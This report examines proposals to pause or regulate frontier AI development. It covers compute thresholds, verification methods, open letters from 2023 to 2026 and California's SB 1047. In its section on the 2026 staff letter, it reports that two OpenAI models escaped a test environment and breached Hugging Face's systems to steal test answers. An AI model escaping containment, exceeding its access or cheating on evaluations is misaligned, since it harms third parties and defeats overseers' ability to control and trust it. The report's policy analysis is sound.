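# Proposals to regulate or pause AI development: what makes them technically concrete, and how critics judge whether they would work

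## What a proposal has to specify before it can be carried out

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have published proposals to regulate, slow or pause AI development. Most focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A pause would halt a defined kind of development for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing would let capabilities keep improving, but more slowly. The proposers' concerns include AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and, in the most extreme case, AI systems that people can no longer control.

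The idea of slowing AI development gained support inside the industry in September 2026. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press round-up *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a detailed plan for slowing down and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had voiced support for pacing. Other tech leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

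A proposal to regulate or pause AI development has to specify who must stop doing what, and how others would know they had stopped. Critics often call these proposals unworkable, but nobody can judge that from a proposal's aim alone, because most of the difficulty is in these details. The details depend on how companies build AI models.

### How developers build a frontier model

Training an AI model takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install in large data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that one frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs. A small number of factories make nearly all of these chips, and the factories depend on a handful of suppliers for lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Governments can therefore act before any training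 begins, by limiting chip production, tracking sales or making the owners of large data centres register.

A model is a huge collection of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) across trillions of tokens, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. A rule for this stage might cap the size of the training run or require a licence for it.

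Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rules are harder to apply to post-training. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, and that many of those developers are companies other than the one that pretrained it.

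Next, the company usually uses the model internally. Running a finished model, as opposed to training it, is called inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour behind a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI systems now do some of that labour. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that companies must not let this cycle run without human oversight, because they are so uncertain whether their models have the aims they intended. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not cover internal use.

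A company can release a model in two main ways. It can sell access while keeping the model's parameters, or weights, on its own servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to copy and modify. Regulators can require tests before either kind of release, but they have little control over the model once its weights are published.

Intervening early has a large practical advantage because training is conspicuous. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government might need. If a dangerous model already exists, a limit on training comes too late, and authorities would have to watch inference on far more machines.

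### Counting training compute

Many proposals define their limits by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand A100s running at that speed without pause would take about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

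For pretraining, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula agrees with official practice. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the formula gives.

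Heim and Koessler list four reasons why compute is an attractive target for regulation: it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and using less of it to avoid regulation generally produces a weaker model. Its main weakness is that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. This wide range makes it hard to predict how quickly a fixed compute limit would become outdated.

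### Eight questions

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a design for what they call a compute pause button, separate three jobs: setting a rule, enforcing it and verifying that people keep it. They compare these to tax codes, payroll withholding and audits. Without a clear rule, auditors have no benchmark; without audits, evasion stays hidden. For a limit on AI development the jobs break down further, into eight questions that an implementation plan must answer:

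1. What activity does the rule limit?
2. By what measurement?
3. At what threshold, that is, at what value of the measurement does the rule begin to apply?
4. Whom does it bind?
5. Who checks, and with what access?
6. What follows a breach?
7. Where do the blocked effort and the unbound actors go?
8. What ends or revises the limit?

Take a toy rule: "no training run above 10^26 FLOP". It has a number in it and looks precise.

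The *activity* that the toy rule covers is a training run, but it is unclear where one run stops and another begins. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the weights to a second company, which continues training with another 9 × 10^25. Neither run exceeds the threshold, yet training the finished model took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. A drafter can close this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model, whoever used it. The European Commission (2025) does so in its guidelines on the EU's AI law when a developer builds on existing weights. The toy rule also permits everything except training, including using an existing model to automate AI research.

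*Measurement* requires deciding which operations count. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It does not count failed experiments or the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. It allows estimates to be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. A reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be as much as 1.17 × 10^26, so the example model above could fall on either side of the toy rule's threshold.

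The larger dispute is whether to count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. But they also reported that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a stage that adds little to the compute total can still greatly affect the model. Their advice also dates from 2024, before reinforcement learning became as central as it is now. Some proposals measure something other than training compute. For instance, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

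The *threshold* of 10^26 FLOP needs a justification, and recent evidence makes one hard to find. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Had the toy rule taken effect in January 2026, it would have allowed most of those releases. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If some dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, in two years it will require about 10^25 at a threefold yearly improvement, and less than 3 × 10^22 at a sixtyfold improvement. A regulator who does not know the rate of improvement cannot write a sensible schedule for lowering the threshold.

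The toy rule doesn't specify *whom it binds*. It could apply to the company that designs the model, the cloud provider that rents out the chips, or the state where the data centre is located. A national law binds firms within its jurisdiction, while a treaty binds governments. Military computing is a problem for a treaty because states may, Barnett expects, refuse to open sensitive military data centres to foreign inspectors.

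Most of the technical work is in verification, the ways outsiders check that a party is keeping a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm parts of the register, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

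Reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 89 million chip-hours on A100s running at peak speed. A data centre with 20,000 of those chips has 175 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to confirm how about half of them were used to rule out a violation at that site. If algorithmic progress forced the threshold down to 10^25, they would have to confirm about 95%. Real training runs fall short of peak speed and need more chip-hours, so inspectors could confirm a smaller share. But if several sites shared one run, each would contribute fewer chip-hours, and inspectors would have to confirm a larger share at each site.

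Another option is to make the forbidden training run physically harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text a model produces for users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across many sets. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but no access to anyone's code. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company, can detect different things, such as what staff are using an unreleased model for.

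On the *consequences of a breach*, Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish measures that block a violation in advance, such as chips that stop working beyond a licensed amount of computation, from measures that punish it afterwards, such as fines and seizures. The difference matters more for a ban on training than for taxes, because an authority can collect unpaid tax years later, while a fine would leave the forbidden model in existence. A trained model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest openly published ones, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting model weights an unsolved problem.

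*Blocked effort* can shift to other work or other developers. Under the toy rule, a company could move its pretraining budget to research on better algorithms, to many runs just below the line, or to inference, since letting a model work longer on a problem can raise its performance. Developers outside the rule could keep training, perhaps on smuggled chips. A limit could also create an overhang, which is unused capacity for progress that builds up under the limit and can cause a jump when it ends. Heim and Koessler put the historical growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. If the industry kept adding chips at that pace during a two-year cap, the first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the cap allowed. With algorithmic progress at the low estimate of threefold a year, that run would be equivalent to one 144 times the cap using the old algorithms. Limits on chip production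 and on research would shrink the overhang but make the rule far more intrusive. The size of the jump also depends on how much algorithmic progress researchers can make without large runs to test their ideas on, which is uncertain.

Finally, the toy rule has no *exit condition*, a stated event or finding that ends or relaxes a restriction. An exit condition can be a date, which is easy to apply but may have nothing to do with the danger, or it can be a finding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and accepts that this might take decades of research. Such a plan still has to specify who makes the finding and on what evidence.

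A proposal that sets a compute threshold also has to specify how the threshold will be revised. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if models above it turn out to pose little risk or if falling costs bring many small developers under the rule.

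### Three meanings of "unworkable"

A critic who calls a proposal unworkable may mean that it is underspecified, that it is technically impossible, or that it is possible but governments and companies are unlikely to adopt it or keep to it. Judging each complaint requires different evidence.

Whether a proposal is underspecified depends on its text and any accompanying guidance. One test is to describe a planned training run to two engineers separately and ask each whether the rule allows it. If they disagree, the drafters need to make the rule clearer. They usually can, as the Commission's pages on what counts as compute illustrate, so underspecification is seldom a reason to abandon an idea. But a precise rule can still measure the wrong thing, and companies can then game it by meeting the letter of the measurement while defeating its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*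 (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes the A800, a chip that complied with the US export controls of October 2022 but could still handle complex AI tasks, and that sold very well in China until the government rewrote the rules a year later.

Whether a proposal is technically possible is a question for engineers, who can test it by building prototypes and having skilled adversaries try to defeat them. According to Reuel and colleagues, regulators would need to be able to assess AI systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them against theft and tampering, turn legal goals into technical standards, and monitor the wider industry. They find open problems in each of these areas. For example, nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a customer's chips are training a model if the customer adds noise to the signals being monitored or splits the job across several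 cloud accounts.

Barnett and colleagues graded 35 possible measures by readiness. They judged that 15 face no technological hurdle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers. Another 12 need significant effort. The remaining eight, including chips that report their own location and hardware that enforces limits on its own use, lack working prototypes or a full definition. These grades are preliminary estimates by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, but they acknowledge that most of the plans they examined depend on something in the least ready group.

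Critics do not always say whether they mean that nobody has built a mechanism yet or, more strongly, that nobody can build it. Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods need years of research, but that one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips could be ready for use in under two years. The Anthropic disclosure prompted a dispute of this kind. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Published figures for those models would do much to settle the dispute.

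Whether anyone will adopt a plan and keep to it depends on incentives. Evidence includes official statements, votes, what rivals would gain by cheating, and the record of comparable agreements. In September 2026 the signs were mixed. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Geo News, named competition, US government reluctance and geopolitics as the obstacles. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could prove harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. However, Huamani reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the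 START treaties despite deep distrust. A single serious accident could overturn predictions about political will, so they deserve less confidence than findings about hardware.

Technical complaints can also become political ones, and vice versa. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access often substitutes for missing technology. A state that cannot verify a rival's chips remotely can send inspectors to count them, but only if the rival lets them in, so the obstacle becomes political. Delay turns political obstacles into technical ones. Barnett classes a state's refusal of inspections as reversible, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If governments wait until a single consumer GPU can train a dangerous model, they probably won't be able to limit training compute, even if they are willing to by then.

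## Open letters calling for a pause or slowdown, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which became the best-known call to pause AI development. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two later letters, from 2025 and 2026, made quite different requests.

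### What the 2023 letter specified

The letter is reasonably clear on two of the eight questions, namely what activity the rule limits and where the blocked effort should go. The rule would limit training, but labs could go on selling GPT-4 and building products with it. They would redirect their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, and would work with outside experts on shared safety protocols.

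The letter was much less clear about how to measure a model's power. Developers find out how powerful a model is by testing it, but the pause had to apply before they trained it. A lab could have tested a model at intervals during training and stopped once it overtook GPT-4, but the letter named no tests. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested training compute as a proxy for power and wrote that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it didn't give a number for the threshold.

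The obvious threshold was the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had not published. In April the institute reproduced an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, or 71 times as much. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, so the formula C = 6 × N × D gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and, multiplied by 71, roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The institute could therefore have proposed a provisional threshold within weeks, although only OpenAI knew how accurate the estimate was.

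Such a threshold would still have matched "more powerful than GPT-4" imperfectly. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 to 8 in six months, so by the end of the pause a developer could have trained a better model than GPT-4 without exceeding the threshold.

The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute. The institute replied, "That point is now", but asked instead for a limit on the power of AI systems, which is harder to measure.

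The letter offered no method of verification, but it needed one because outsiders had no good way to check what the leading lab was training. According to The Decoder (2023), Morgan Stanley had inferred in February from Nvidia's graphics card sales that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. An early version of the letter made the same claim, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied in April.

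The institute didn't name the labs it meant, though its FAQ described them as a very small pool. It also didn't propose a penalty for a lab that broke the pause. The government moratorium was a fallback in case the labs failed to agree. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that companies would immediately challenge a moratorium in court, and that the US government lacked the staff and technology to check whether they complied, so it would probably have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance.

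The exit condition was ambiguous too. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum. In its later policy paper, the institute described the request as a pause until labs had protocols to ensure that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Such a pause could have lasted indefinitely rather than ending after six months, because nobody knew whether a lab could ever meet that standard of proof.

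The ambiguity also affected the institute's reply to worries about China. The investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), had argued that Chinese and Russian developers would not stop even if American ones did. The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is plausible for a six-month pause, but it doesn't cover one lasting until labs can prove their systems safe.

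### Objections from developers and researchers

Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Fox News reported that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust and with the need for more rigorous safety work, but did not think the letter was the "optimal way to address it". He also complained that it ignored safety issues in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which gave the model internet access and other new abilities.

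This last criticism is sound, because a company can make a model more dangerous by connecting it to tools, and a pause on training would not prevent that. Another weakness is that a six-month pause might have delayed some companies and not others. In May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months, so OpenAI could have joined the pause without delaying its next major model. Google, which was preparing its Gemini model, might have had to stop work, depending on whether anyone expected Gemini to be more powerful than GPT-4.

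However, Altman did not hold every public statement to the same standard. At the end of May he signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that it had hardly more nuance than the March letter he had criticised. The distinction is defensible because the extinction statement named a priority, while the March letter called on companies to stop doing something. But OpenAI held some of the information the March letter lacked, including how much compute GPT-4 had taken.

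Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", arguing that only government intervention could enforce it. The institute's position on enforcement was close to his, since the letter called for government action if voluntary agreement failed. The institute's Anthony Aguirre moved closer to Ng's view a year later in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which acknowledged that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up, and concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside".

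Ng opposed a pause because he thought governments would be pausing a technology they did not understand. He also disputed the need for one, so more technical detail would have done little to persuade him. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he argued that fears about speculative risks distract from present harms, exaggerate what AI can do and threaten to slow beneficial progress.

Others thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in TIME that a six-month moratorium would not fix the situation and that the public deserved to hear how bad it was.

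Anthropic's chief executive raised a different objection in September 2026, in an essay setting out his own plan for slowing frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because it was unclear what developers would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception. Studying them to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth slowing down for because researchers can learn a great deal from how they go wrong.

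Amodei has a good point about alignment research, but the institute did say that labs should use the time to write safety protocols, and governments to set up regulators, audits and systems for tracking large amounts of computing power. Much of that work did not require studying more capable models. If governments had begun it in 2023, a slowdown in 2026 would have been easier to organise.

### The institute's reply: *Policymaking in the Pause*

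Three weeks after the letter, the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper with seven recommendations for governments. The part most directly relevant to a pause concerns access to computing power. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment, including a plan for minimising harm, before getting large amounts of specialised compute. Governments would monitor the use of compute in data centres, and firmware (the basic software built into a chip) would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. Suppliers of high-performance hardware and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were. The institute wanted these checks because US export licensing covered only certain destinations, and Chinese companies were getting round it by renting chips from cloud providers.

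The other recommendations would regulate AI with or without a pause:

- Independent auditors would certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before deployment.
- National agencies would oversee advanced AI, and would decide which systems fell under their authority.
- Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
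- Developers would watermark their models so that investigators could trace leaks.
- Governments would spend more on technical safety research, which would get at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratories.
- New standards would help people recognise AI-generated content and know when they were talking to a chatbot.

The paper answers some of Altman's criticism. It explains why compute is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, and identifies data centres and chip suppliers as the places to monitor it. It does not define a training run or set out penalties for a lab that continued. The immediate pause also had no threshold, because the institute left that to agencies that did not yet exist in most countries.

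Regulators also could not have relied on new chip firmware for a pause that began in March 2023, since Barnett and colleagues still put comparable hardware in their least ready group two years later. The institute conceded that governments might not fully achieve its recommendations within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. It later developed the paper into proposals for US law, and *Developing possible AI rules for the US* would require developers to register large training runs with the federal government.

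### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute launched a second major letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Its one-sentence demand is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

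The 2023 letter would have let training resume after six months unless somebody extended the pause. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition continues by default until those who want to build superintelligence show that there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions are met. Scientific consensus might mean a survey of AI researchers, a report by an international panel or agreement among national academies, and these could give different results. Public buy-in might mean opinion polls, legislative votes or referendums, and it is unclear whether every country's public would count.

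The sentence also leaves its central term undefined. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is too vague for an engineer to determine whether a particular training run is forbidden. The 2023 letter used an existing model as its reference point, but no superintelligence exists to compare a planned model with. A series of permitted improvements might also lead to one without any single step clearly breaking the rule. This problem is more serious if AI systems are doing much of the research, because developers may have little time between noticing that a model is close to the line and crossing it.

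A supporter can reply that the public can oppose companies building such a system without first settling on a technical definition. Legislators can choose a measurable substitute later, as they had to for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill. This seems right about the statement's purpose, but 134,015 people might agree with the sentence and still disagree about whether it would affect any model that a company plans to train next year, so the number is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

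Few people at the leading companies signed. *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), a count by the institute, found six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in corporate leadership. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the only executive who signed.

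### The 2026 letter from AI company staff

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Two non-profits supported it, identified in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* as Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

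The AI workers who signed the letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some coverage missed this, including a CNN report that ABC7 published as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing development later, with a third party to support it, and did not want a pause.

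The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models had then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside and outside the labs, and that alarm probably helped the letter attract signatures.

The table compares the number of signatories at each company with the number who had signed the 2025 statement. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the researcher Andrew Trask counted the 2026 signatures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the evening of 28 July and divided them by staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Meta figure comes from a slightly earlier copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*.

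| Company | 2025 statement | 2026 letter | Share of staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 5 (DeepMind only) | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 0 | 62 | not calculated |

The percentages are rough, since LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of staff and include people who have nothing to do with AI research. The earlier copy of the list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and the total passed 1,200 within a day. Senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

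Altman's position had changed as well. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and spoke of "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet the 2026 letter has less technical detail than the one he criticised in 2023. It contains no threshold, duration or exit condition, and does not define "pace". It needs less detail because the signatories were asking for help to work those things out.

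### Does a call to action owe technical detail?

The best defence of a vague letter is that it can help labs coordinate in a way that a detailed plan cannot. In its 2023 FAQ, the institute guessed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. Each might slow down if it believed the others would, but none could be sure. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the 2026 letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. A public list of signatories can create it even if the letter includes no technical details, such as compute limits.

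Adding detail to a letter can reduce the number of people who sign it. Suppose 1,000 employees want a way to slow AI but are split evenly among four mechanisms. A letter that names one mechanism would get 250 signatures, making a majority view look marginal. Mowshowitz praises the 2026 letter for avoiding this problem. People could sign it without believing it was time to slow down, and they didn't have to agree on how severe the risks were.

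If a letter is mainly meant to show support, verifying its signatures matters more than providing technical detail. The institute initially failed to do this properly in 2023, and admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it improved its checks.

Supporters can also fill in details later. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in an online debate about a pause after the 2023 letter broadly agreed on what a working pause would require. Governments would ban models above some limit (such as GPT-4's training compute), monitor high-performance chips, and stop exporting them to countries that did not take part. The participants still disagreed about whether such a pause could work and whether it would be good.

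One argument for demanding detail is that the harms of a pause depend on how governments enforce it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay opposing a moratorium, places the burden of proof on those who advocate one and warns that the global institutions needed to enforce it could raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who signed the 2023 letter could have had in mind a promise among a few companies, which carries almost none of that risk, or worldwide surveillance of computing, which might carry a lot.

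Vague wording can also hide disagreement about the problem itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this criticism of the 2026 letter in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face breach, while many signatories meant future AI systems that could replace humanity. Better security might be an adequate response to such incidents, but he thinks it would be futile against AI systems of that kind. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

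How much detail an open letter needs should depend on what it calls for and how soon. The 2023 letter called on labs to pause immediately, so it needed a threshold they could apply to their next training run. A provisional compute limit, with a promise to revise it, would have been enough. The letter did not need to include a full inspection system, which would have taken experts months to design. By this standard, Altman's criticism was fair, but it was a reason to improve the request, not to reject it.

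Little evidence suggests that a better definition would have changed the outcome. The institute proposed compute as the measure within days and explained how governments could monitor it within weeks, but no company paused. Competition and doubts about whether a pause was necessary seem to have been larger obstacles than the lack of a specific number.

The 2026 signatories can more reasonably leave the measurements to later work, but they named no lead agency, budget or deadline. A government could therefore claim to support their request while doing very little. Schulman wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. The companies that endorsed the letter could do much of that work, since they already hold the data on training runs and internal use that outsiders lacked in 2023.

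## Laws that draw the line by training compute

Unlike an open letter, a law has to specify its threshold, because a company needs to know before it starts a training run whether the law applies. The main laws on frontier models set theirs by the number of operations used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied above 10^26 operations. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, uses the same figure, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. These laws impose safety duties on developers that cross the threshold rather than halting development. But a pause defined by compute would need the same kind of threshold, so it would have the same problems.

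### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In the final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In 2024 the compute test was harder to meet than the cost test, because a run of 10^26 operations on A100 chips at 40% of their peak speed takes about 220 million chip-hours, which costs more than $100 million unless the chips rent for under 45 cents an hour.

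Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the means for a "full shutdown" and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill let the developer decide when to order a shutdown, but the developer had to describe those conditions in its protocol.

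The central duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful developer would have done in the same position. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

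SB 1047's duties began before release. A developer had to assess the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and could not use it that way, even internally, if the risk was unreasonable. Its testing procedure also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The bill therefore applied to some automated AI research that a rule taking effect only at release would miss.

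*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to the governor, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the auditor unredacted documents. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to ask customers whether they intended to train a covered model. The bill defined such a cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

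SB 1047 had a separate rule for modified models, because customers often fine-tune models that others trained. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible. As printed, however, the definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than $10 million, so a copy altered for a few thousand dollars appears to be neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting slip, since the developer's protocol had to cover later modifications of any kind. The gap still matters because removing a model's safeguards is often cheap.

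### The developers' letters and the amendments

According to *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of the bill, from April 2024, exempted developers from many duties only if they determined before training that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. This was close to impossible, because developers can't test a model before it exists and would have had to predict specific capabilities from the size of the training run. The final text moved the main assessment to after training.

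In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta also objected that the bill would expose companies that publish model weights to liability for what other people did with them, and that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist.

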